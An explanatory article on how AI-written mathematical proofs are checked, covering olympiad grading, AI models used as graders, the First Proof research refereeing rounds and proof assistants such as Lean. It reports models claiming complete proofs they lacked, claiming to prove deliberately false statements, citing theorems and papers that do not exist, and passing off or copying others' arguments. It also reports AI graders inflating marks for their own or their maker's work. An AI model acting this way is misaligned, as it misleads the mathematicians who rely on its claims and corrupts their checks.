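# How mathematical results claimed by AI are checked by human referees and proof assistants

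## What has to be checked in a mathematical claim

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from definitions and from results that mathematicians have already proved. A statement that has a proof is called a theorem. Mathematicians and others build on theorems, so someone has to check the proofs first, and for most of the history of mathematics other mathematicians did this. Since 2025 proofs have also come from AI systems, mainly language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of it and which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These proofs arrive faster than experts can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released 722 AI-generated manuscripts at once, The Indian Express reported. People grade such proofs like exam answers, experts referee them, readers search the literature to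 find out whether a result is new, and computers verify proofs that a person or an AI system has rewritten in a formal language.

### Final answers and proofs

Some problems, such as "What is 14 + 28?", have a number as their answer. Anyone with an answer key can quickly check a reply without looking at the solver's reasoning. This makes such problems convenient for testing AI systems, but a lucky guess gets the same mark as sound reasoning.

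Other problems ask for a proof, for example that the sum of two even numbers is always even. The solver already knows that the statement is true and has to show why. Checking examples such as 14 + 28 and 6 + 10 isn't enough, because there are infinitely many pairs of even numbers, and even a million examples wouldn't rule out an exception. The proof uses the definition of an even number as twice some whole number. Any two even numbers can therefore be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b). Since a + b is a whole number, the sum is twice a whole number and therefore even.

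Suppose a careless solver, asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, writes 2a for both numbers. The sum is 4a, which is even, and the text looks much like the correct proof, but it only covers the case where the two numbers are equal. The same reasoning would "prove" that the sum of two even numbers is always divisible by four, which is false because 2 + 4 = 6. Since the solver's conclusion is true, only a marker who reads the argument will notice the error.

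### The four questions

Anyone who checks a mathematical claim has to find out whether every step is valid, whether the theorem proved is the one the author claimed, whether the result is new, and whether anyone understands why it is true.

Every step of a proof has to be valid, because one careless error can invalidate the proof and other work that depends on it. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because one contained a sign error. According to The Indian Express, the error invalidated an argument and a construction on which the other two depended.

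A proof can be correct without proving the intended theorem. For example, a solver asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even might prove it only for multiples of four. Every step holds and the theorem is true, but it is narrower than the one intended. The extra condition is easy to notice here, but it can be easy to overlook in research, where a theorem may take pages to state. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, the sociologist Greiffenhagen (2023) quotes a referee who noted that the main result of one paper took two pages just to state in detail.

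Novelty has to be checked for the argument as well as the theorem. One result OpenAI has announced improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can pack together in 1,000 or more dimensions. According to Scientific American, the AI-generated proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator, but the text presented that argument as original, which Miller called plagiarism.

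The last question, about understanding, still matters once a proof is known to be right. Kevin Buzzard's *What is the point of computers?* (2022) describes how Mario Carneiro used software in 2020 to translate a proof of the prime number theorem from one formal language into another. The theorem describes how prime numbers thin out as they get larger. The translation worked, but it ran to tens of thousands of lines of primitive code without a single comment, and Buzzard, a mathematician, judged that it gave a human reader no information except that the theorem was true. That may be enough for an engineer who only needs the theorem, but not for most mathematicians, who read proofs for methods they can use on the next problem. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, told Leiden University (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding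 of mathematics. Twenty-five leading mathematicians made a similar point in an open letter about AI laboratories, which called solving problems a "tool and proxy" for insight, as Mint reported in *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

No single checker answers all four questions. Graders at school competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad check validity and whether the solver proved what the problem asked. They don't check novelty, because the organisers already have a solution. Journal referees check validity, the statement and novelty, and also judge whether the result matters. Curators of lists of open problems, such as the several hundred left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, decide when a problem counts as solved and whether someone had already solved it.

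A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, so that the computer can check each step. Most AI-written formal proofs use Lean, a proof assistant and programming language that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. They draw on Mathlib, Lean's free shared library of definitions and proved theorems, whose contributors range from undergraduates to professional mathematicians. Lean is very good at checking whether a proof is valid, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem that a mathematician had in mind. Lean also can't help judge the value of a result. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that it will certify a statement as trivial as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

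### How a journal referees a proof

Before AI, journal refereeing was the most important check in research. Greiffenhagen studied it through 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports and other correspondence.

An author usually posts the paper on the arXiv, a public server that doesn't referee papers, and submits it to a journal. At the most prestigious journals, the editors first ask several senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on how important the result is. They look for someone, often younger, to check that the result is correct only if those opinions are favourable. Usually one person does this, because reading a proof properly takes so much work that editors think it wasteful to ask two people. The referee typically knows who the author is but stays anonymous.

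Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though one thought 50 hours not unusual and another recalled doing nothing else for about six weeks. Few of them read line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument and then for the places where the real difficulty must lie, which an expert who has tried the problem can often guess in advance. One said that he would open a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". They skim whatever seems routine. They read much more closely when a result looks too strong for its methods or when the writing suddenly turns sloppy. They also check a new PhD's proof more carefully than one by somebody with a long record in the same area.

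Referees seldom find an outright mistake. Far more often they find a gap, meaning a step they cannot follow, and ask the author to explain it, which the author usually can. Andrew Wiles readily answered most of the questions that Nick Katz, a referee of his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailed him, but one question exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed this flaw when he attended Wiles's lectures on the proof. Sometimes a gap is never resolved, because the author remains sure of the step but cannot explain it to the referee's satisfaction, and the referee cannot find a mistake in it. These problems are worse in long proofs. After years of work, the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, could not certify all of it.

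Ten hours of reading is a small part of the time a paper waits. Research that Greiffenhagen cites found that the delay between posting a preprint and publishing in a journal is more than a year in mathematics, longer than in other disciplines. *Culture Change In Store for SIAM Journals* reports that the journals of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics took 12.8 months on average from submission to acceptance in about 2012. Trefethen, who wrote it as the society's president, wanted to reduce that to eight or nine. The American Mathematical Society has its editors write to any author who has waited 12 months without a decision, to explain the delay and offer the chance to withdraw.

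### Why a published proof can still be wrong

Mathematicians know that referees are bound to miss some mistakes because of how they read. Most of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed thought that refereeing "adds a bit of certainty" and held the author responsible for the rest.

Nobody has a good figure for how many published proofs are wrong. The best-known estimate comes from *Errors in Proofs* by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2019), which examines all 84 reviews of published papers that one careful algebraist, George Bergman, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman reported errors in 28 of the papers, a third, and in 11 of those the result itself was incorrect. This suggests that a faulty proof of a true theorem is at least as common as a false theorem. The reviews reflect one man's reading in one specialty, and Lamport had to judge for himself which slips were errors and which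 were typos. He sees no reason to expect other fields to differ much, but he hasn't tested that.

Even the best journals publish errors. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists a theorem from the *Annals of Mathematics* of 1999 that its author retracted in 2007, and one from *Inventiones Mathematicae* of 2005 that its authors retracted in 2009. Errors can also last a long time. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, published a result with Mikhail Kapranov in 1990. Nautilus recounts that Carlos Simpson published a paper in 1998 indicating that the result might be mistaken, but Voevodsky believed it until the autumn of 2013, when he confirmed that it was wrong. His explanation, which Bernstein quotes, was that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct.

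Mathematicians mostly discover such errors later, when they try to use the result or prove it another way. A theorem that many people rely on therefore gets a second, much harsher check, while an error in one that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely.

AI models have lately begun to do some of this checking. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes one attempt in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, had OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for counterexamples, that is, cases where a theorem fails. The model flagged a major error in about 6% of 656 papers posted between the start of 2025 and the end of July 2026, and in two of 137 papers (1.5%) from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what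 it found, though he allows that a model may be worse at finding errors in arguments that an AI wrote. Searching for counterexamples can't detect a flawed proof of a true theorem, so these rates give little indication of how many of the proofs are correct.

### Why fluent text is weak evidence

A language model writes a proof the same way it writes any other text. During training, software adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast quantity of text, including textbooks and research papers. Developers then train it further on problems, rewarding attempts that reach the right answer or, increasingly, formal proofs that a proof assistant accepts. When asked for a proof, the model computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It often works through and discards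 several approaches before it writes the version the user sees. This training makes valid steps more likely, and the strongest models of 2026 produce many of them. But the procedure doesn't separately test whether a step is valid unless someone adds a test. The model writes "it follows that" because those words are probable at that point, and they read just as smoothly when the step is invalid.

This takes away some of the signs that referees rely on. A human author has a track record and often writes up a lemma (a smaller result on the way to the main one) badly when unsure of it, whereas a model's prose is equally assured throughout. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, warns that AI tools can produce incorrect arguments that are hard to tell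 from correct proofs. Buzzard describes an example from the summer of 2026 in his blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. He gave two language models classic papers on a topic in number theory and had them write an exposition together. He then sent it to a team called Logos, whose formalization tool he wanted to try, and they replied with an explicit counterexample to one of the exposition's claims.

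Craven (2026) writes in *Where will all the papers go?* that his trust in AI-written and human-written mathematics is converging. He says he can now get a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem at the press of a button, but he would still have to read it to know whether its results were true. He worries about who will read such papers. The number of mathematics papers on the arXiv rose 56%, from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August, and the supply of qualified referees has not grown with it.

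## How people graded olympiad proofs written by AI

An olympiad solution is one of the easiest serious proofs to check. It usually runs to a few pages, the organisers already have a solution, and the graders agree in advance what each part is worth. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the strongest school students of each country, graders mark each of six solutions from 0 to 7 and give partial credit sparingly. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI. Even so, AI systems' marks in 2025 and 2026 depended heavily on who graded them and on how many attempts each system made.

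### Six problems from March 2025

By early 2025 the leading language models scored as well as top students in contests that ask only for a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), from the group that runs MathArena, tested whether such models could also write proofs. They used the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which sets six proof problems over two days for students who have qualified through earlier contests. They ran the models on the problems within hours of their release, before published solutions could enter any model's training data.

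The first six models were o1-pro and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 from Anthropic, Flash-Thinking from Google, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Each attempted every problem four times. The models were told in the instructions that human judges would grade their answers and that they would lose marks for skipping important steps. Before grading, the team removed each model's name and intermediate reasoning and converted the solutions to PDFs.

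Four judges graded the proofs. Each had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the 2024 contest and cleared up some misunderstandings. Two judges then graded each problem independently, so each judge handled three problems.

The USAMO doesn't publish official solutions or a grading scheme, so the judges wrote their own schemes, using solutions from a popular problem-solving forum that they had checked. Problem 1, for example, asks for a proof that the digits of n^k in base 2n are all larger than any chosen number d once the odd number n is large enough. With n = 5 the base is 10, and 5² is 25, with digits 2 and 5. With n = 101 the base is 202, and 101² is 10,201, which equals 50 × 202 + 101, so its digits are 50 and 101. The scheme gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting the formula in a form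 that is easy to bound, two for proving the bound, and one for giving a value of n beyond which the claim holds. A solver who assumed without proof that n^k has at most k digits lost the last point. Judges could also award points for valid approaches the scheme didn't cover, and they wrote down a reason for every mark.

Petrov and colleagues published each score as the mean over the two judges and all four attempts. This can hide disputes between the judges, since a 0 and a 7 average to 3.5. The team put the judges' written reasons online, where readers can look for such cases.

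All six models averaged 2.0 points or less out of 42 (under 5%). DeepSeek-R1 got 2.0 and o3-mini got 0.9. The team then added five more models. xAI's Grok 3 also averaged 2.0, and one of its attempts at Problem 1 was the only perfect solution among the 168 from the seven weakest models. The other four did better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3 points (about 25%), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini got 9.1 and 8.0, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 from the end of May got 12.6 (30%). Most of these points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

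The later scores are weaker evidence than the first six. The judges did not grade the added models fully anonymously. Of the four that scored better, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so the other three could have been trained on the problems or their solutions.

### What the judges found wrong

Models have improved so much since then that the scores are out of date, but the judges' notes still show what a grader has to look for. For each failed solution, the judges recorded the first place where the reasoning broke down and classified the failure as faulty logic, a false or unproved assumption, an approach that could never have worked, or a mistake in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. Most of the models calculated well, with the original DeepSeek-R1 as the main exception. o3-mini often skipped an essential step by labelling it "trivial".

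One of the logic errors is in Claude 3.7's attempt at Problem 2. The problem concerns a polynomial whose roots are all distinct and nonzero. Contestants must prove that if every divisor of a certain lower degree k has a zero coefficient, then the polynomial has a nonreal root. A natural plan is to assume that all the roots are real and look for a divisor of degree k with no zero coefficients, which would be a contradiction. Any k of the roots give a divisor of degree k.

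Claude 3.7 fixed all but one of the k roots and compared two choices for the last one. It assumed that both choices made the same coefficient of the divisor zero, and deduced that one coefficient built from the fixed roots had to be zero as well. It then wrote that "continuing this logic" all the coefficients built from the fixed roots would be zero, which is impossible, and concluded that some choice of the last root always works. The judges marked this as a leap because the argument had dealt with only one of those coefficients.

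The conclusion is false. The polynomial with the roots 3, 6, −9 and −2 is a counterexample when k is 3 and the roots 3 and 6 are fixed. Choosing −9 as the last root gives x³ − 63x + 162, which has no x² term. Choosing −2 gives x³ − 7x² + 36, which has no x term, so both choices fail. The theorem still holds for this polynomial, because the roots 3, −9 and −2 give x³ + 8x² − 15x − 54, which has no zero coefficient.

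Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the judges also noticed that the models almost always presented their solutions as complete. The only exceptions that Petrov and colleagues mention are two attempts by o3 at Problem 2. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck, it often cited theorems that don't seem to exist. All four of its attempts at Problem 6 cited works that the judges couldn't find.

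Some errors came from how developers trained the models. Training on problems with numerical answers commonly requires the model to put its final answer in a box, so that software can find and score it. On Problem 5, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then put only the number 2 in the box.

Even the correct solutions were often inelegant. Nine of the 44 attempts at Problem 4, a geometry problem, succeeded, all by long algebraic calculation without any geometric idea. Such proofs take longer to check and give little insight into the figure.

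### AI models as graders

Grading of this quality takes experts a long time, so Petrov and colleagues also tried using AI models as judges. They gave o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 the grading scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer, and had them grade the same proofs.

o3-mini and Claude 3.7 were far too generous. The human judges gave o3-mini's solutions 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini as a grader gave them 19.5. o4-mini came much closer to the judges. It gave the updated DeepSeek-R1 12.0 points against their 12.6, but it gave o1-pro 12.8 against their 1.2. On average it added about 8.5 points to the totals of OpenAI's models and about 2.8 to those of the others. Petrov and colleagues express this bias as 41.3% more points for OpenAI's solutions. Their appendix, however, defines the percentage as a cut-off that only one random shuffle of the labels in 20 would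 exceed, which makes it a threshold for chance and not the size of the bias. The plain averages are easier to interpret.

o4-mini may have favoured the work of its own maker's models. It may also have rewarded clear writing, because the human judges found the solutions from o1-pro and o3-mini the clearest to read. Either way, Petrov and colleagues judged it unsuitable as the only grader.

A year later, the same group used AI graders for the first pass over USAMO 2026. According to MathArena's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a jury of three models graded each solution, and people then reviewed all of them. The table gives the results for these three models' own solutions, as a percentage of full marks.

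| Marks given by | Solutions by GPT-5.4 | Solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of three, after human review | 95.2 | 74.4 | 47.0 |
| Jury of three | 95.2 | 73.8 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8 | 74.4 | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8 | 80.4 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview alone | 95.2 | 85.7 | 66.1 |

GPT-5.4 and the full jury matched the reviewed scores almost exactly. Gemini and Claude gave weaker work, including their own, scores that were too high. The MathArena team concludes that its automated grading is highly accurate. This comparison probably overstates the jury's accuracy, though, because the reviewers started from the jury's marks and changed those they thought wrong. People may well disagree with a machine more often when they mark a solution from scratch.

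Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared marks from AI graders with marks people gave separately. They made 48 scripts by planting errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, with each error designed to lose a certain number of points. Two experts graded every script. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so mistaking a 0 for a 7 counts 49 times as much as mistaking a 6 for a 7.

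The two experts, who shared a grading scheme, reached a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the scripts and came within one point of each other on 85%. No AI grader reached 0.70, the level commonly accepted for automatic scoring in educational testing, even when given the grading scheme and a correct solution. Without those aids, the best reached 0.53. With them, Gemini 3 Pro Preview typically marked a script about 1.4 points too high, Kimi K2.5 more than two points too high, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 0.6 points too low.

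Ospanov and colleagues, several of whom work for Huawei, also propose a procedure to improve the grading. The model writes a justification for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the justifications are, returning most often to those that score well or that it has seldom examined. This raised Gemini's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four graders they tried it on, at about 0.66.

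These results look worse for AI graders than MathArena's, probably in part because the material was different. The planted errors were subtle by design and spread across the whole range of marks. A strong model's real solutions are mostly correct, and it is easier to give a correct proof full marks than to decide whether a flawed one deserves three points or five. The two studies also tested different models as graders. Neither study gives much reason to trust this kind of grading for research, because a new theorem has no grading scheme or reference solution.

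### Public models at the IMO in 2025

MathArena graded publicly available models on the six problems of the July 2025 IMO. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure close to that of the USAMO test. Every model produced four answers per problem. Expert graders wrote a grading scheme for each problem, and two of them independently graded each anonymised solution.

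The important change was that the model wrote 32 proofs for each answer and then judged them itself in a knockout tournament, comparing them in pairs until one remained. The human graders saw only the winning proof. Each model's 24 graded answers therefore came from 768 proofs.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August after the contest, did best, with 16.0 out of 42 points (38%). Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.3 points, o3 7.0, o4-mini 6.0, Grok 4 5.0 and the updated DeepSeek-R1 2.9. A student needed 19 points for a bronze medal. Generating GPT-5's 24 answers cost about 200 dollars.

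Summaries of these results differed. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported that none of the five models other than GPT-5 had produced a completely correct solution. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* credited Gemini 2.5 Pro with one solved problem because Epoch counted the best of the model's four answers. Balunović and colleagues published averages, and no model averaged the full seven points on any problem, which may explain Scientific American's account.

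### Choosing the best of many attempts

If a model has a 10% chance of writing a correct proof of a problem, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. Somebody still has to find the correct proof, and a random pick would be correct only 10% of the time. A best-of-32 score therefore depends on both how often the model writes a correct proof and how well it recognises one.

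Selection had a large effect at the IMO. One of MathArena's judges looked briefly at some of the unselected proofs, found many of them very weak, and estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the tournament. This is one person's rough estimate, but it suggests that GPT-5's score of 38% is much higher than a user who asked once would have got. The judge also noticed that some of the rejected proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors.

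Selecting among a model's attempts does not help when all of them fail. All six models scored zero on Problem 6, and only Grok 4 scored any points on Problem 2, averaging 0.3.

The USAMO 2025 scores involved no selection, so the difference between Gemini's 25% there and its 32% at the IMO is not good evidence of progress. Comparing models with students is harder still. Scientific American likened best-of-many selection to several students working separately, then submitting only the best solution, which they choose together. Students do try several approaches on scratch paper and discard the failures, and a model that reasons at length before answering does something similar within a single attempt. But a student works alone and has four and a half hours, while a company can run as many attempts in parallel as it is willing to pay for, and the grader can't tell from the finished solution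 how many there were.

### The gold medals of 2025

That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced far better results from models they had not yet released. Each company's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Five human contestants had perfect scores. The two companies had their solutions graded in different ways.

Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI didn't enter the competition. The company ran an experimental model on the published problems, and its researcher Alexander Wei announced the result on July 19. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes Wei as saying that the model worked under the rules for human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Particle.news' *DeepMind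 and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores* reported that former IMO medallists graded the solutions and that confirmation from the IMO was still pending.

Google DeepMind did enter, with a version of its Gemini Deep Think system, and its solutions were graded by IMO coordinators, the officials who mark the students' scripts. The company announced the result two days after OpenAI. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained that the IMO's board had asked laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received due recognition. Google had given Gemini some general hints and a set of worked solutions to other problems, so its conditions weren't quite those of a student either.

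Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's score. He said that graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow", as Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported. He cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the AI systems had used or whether people had helped them.

Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its results. One of the contest's graders, in the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best". The grader argued that asking a few individual coordinators to check some solutions is very different from submitting them through a channel that everyone responsible for the problems and the marking has endorsed. This complaint was about the procedure, not the mathematics, so it does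 not challenge the score of 35 points. The same post warned against comparing AI results from one year to the next, because the contest's content changes so much.

### The 2026 olympiads

MathArena next tried to have official graders mark AI solutions. The organisers of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for university students, agreed to accept one AI submission in late 2025 without telling their jury that AI had written it. The organisers of the Putnam competition, the main contest for undergraduates in North America, accepted six, and their graders knew that AI had written them. The Schweitzer arrangement is the fairer test, because the jury could not mark the submission more harshly or leniently for being written by AI. At the Putnam, a system built on a DeepSeek model scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants.

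GPT-5.4 scored 95% on USAMO 2026, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the month after the contest, scored 98%. A year earlier, the first six models that Petrov and colleagues graded had all scored under 5%. The reviewers consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easiest to follow, while some open models skipped important details or buried the argument in long paragraphs.

The first announcements of perfect scores by AI systems were for the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said that their systems, Celia and dots.note-3.0, had earned 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned perfect scores. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), relaying the French news agency AFP, reports Xiaohongshu's account that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit by a deadline, with no human help during the test, and that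 the organisers then marked the solutions. The claim that the grading was official comes from the companies' own statements.

Reports of four more perfect scores followed, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran these tests. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents based on Claude, Anthropic's model, did the grading and that much of the press treated all six results as equivalent. They are not equivalent. One of the four systems came from the same company as the grader, and Claude Opus 4.6 had been too generous to its own solutions at that year's USAMO. The scores may still be right, but an IMO coordinator's mark would be better evidence.

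Other self-run tests took more precautions. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), from a company that sells an AI coding tool, describes graders who saw the problem, the proof, the grading scheme and reference solutions but not the model's name. Cline told the models not to use the internet and checked the records afterwards to make sure they hadn't. It reports a perfect score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The "gold" in its title means DeepSeek's model passed the year's cut-off, which Cline gives as 29 points, six fewer than in 2025. The cut-off depends on how that year's students score, so a system could win gold in 2026 with a score that would have fallen well short the year before.

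Scores have risen since 2025, but some models still claim to have proofs they don't have, a fault that Petrov and colleagues noticed that year. An olympiad problem that begins "Prove that" always states something true, so the contests don't show what a model does when no proof exists. MathArena tests this by altering statements from the abstracts of recent research papers so that they become false, then asking models to prove them. A model passes if it points out that the statement is false or admits that it has no proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%, which means that Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have proved nearly every false statement it received.

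## How experts referee research proofs written by AI

Unlike the olympiad judges, the referee of a new theorem has no reference solution or grading scheme. A valid proof may follow a route the referee has never seen, and if the problem was open, the referee doesn't know in advance whether the statement is true. On many topics, only a handful of people can understand the argument.

The main test of this kind of refereeing is First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose research problems they have solved but not published. The organisers know the answers, but the solutions can't be in AI systems' training data. First Proof ran three rounds in 2026.

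### The first round

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), on subjects from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Most of the questions came from lemmas in longer works, and each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The mathematicians put the answers online in encrypted form, invited anyone to try the questions, and revealed the answers on February 13, about a week later. They set no grading scheme. A question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so a human expert had to assess each attempt.

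The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems. Two of the proofs held up under expert review. OpenAI also entered a model that it was still training. The company first announced that at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct, then raised the number to six. Mathematicians soon found a possible hole in at least one of the six.

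It is unclear exactly what OpenAI's result measured. The project's rules forbade human mathematical input. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that staff picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, and concedes that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a further admission that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful earlier.

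Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the AI entries together solved at least six of the ten problems. But the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. Experts can also disagree about the same proof. *RMA* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, describes a separate review of answers to these problems, with at least three experts on each. The review counted an answer as correct or incorrect only if all of them agreed, and as inconclusive otherwise.

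### How the second round worked

For the second round, which ended in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they asked mathematicians in many fields for problems with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss a problem with any AI system, except on a service that kept no data, and not to work for AI companies until after September. They also wrote down in advance what was new in their argument and how hard they thought it was.

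One expert refereed each human solution. The organisers then had the contributors try their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because an AI search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the remaining ten problems.

Four systems entered. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more AI models many times to attempt a problem, criticise the attempt and try again. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only publicly available models were eligible, which excluded AI companies' unreleased systems. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems,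 with no human help.

Thirty referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. They received modest research funding for the work, which journal referees don't normally get. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked.

Referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. If a solution contained a gap, the editors asked the referee to imagine that a mathematician who knew the area had fixed it. The referee was to ask for minor revisions if confident enough not to need to see the correction, and for major revisions otherwise. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. A pass therefore meant that the mathematics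 was basically right, but a journal might still have rejected the paper.

### The verdicts

The editors combined the referees' reports into one verdict per solution. The table counts those verdicts.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4,799 |
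| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because OpenAI server errors stopped it from answering Problem 6. Momus also had technical faults, which its developers say corrupted part of the run. Momus's cost is an estimate from list prices.

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against reading the second result as a score of 70%, because the best single system solved only six problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* put ProofCouncil at six or seven and ChatGPT at four or five, because some answers were borderline between minor and major revisions. ProofCouncil solved one more problem than ChatGPT alone and cost 27 times as much.

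Problem 3 required the most judgment. It involves nonnegative weights that add up to 1, with one coin tossed for each weight. Each coin lands heads with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights are, the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p.

The inequality fails for every p between 1/2 and 1 when there are two equal weights. The total is then 0, 1/2 or 1, so it reaches p only if both coins land heads, which has probability p², less than p. With three equal weights, the inequality fails for every p between 1/3 and 1/2, because at least two coins must land heads, and the probability of that, 3p² − 2p³, is less than p. The question is hard for p up to 1/3. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking it to a 40-year-old conjecture.

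The referees therefore had no complete solution to compare the proofs with. ProofCouncil proved the inequality when p is 1/k for any whole number k, and when p is 2/k for k of 6 or more. The 2/k result seems to be new, and all three referees asked only for minor revisions. Momus proved the 1/k case by copying a published argument without credit, and wrongly conjectured that the inequality holds for no other p above zero. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT both claimed to prove the inequality for the whole range up to 1/3, but both relied on two lemmas that they attributed to papers that don't contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas, and one of ChatGPT's was close to a conjecture that is still open. The solutions from Momus, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT were all rejected.

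### What the referees objected to

The referees repeatedly found routine steps worked out in meticulous detail and the hardest step passed over with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation that didn't support it. For Problem 4, a geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, then deduced the result in a few lines. All three referees noticed that Guth's paper contains no such theorem.

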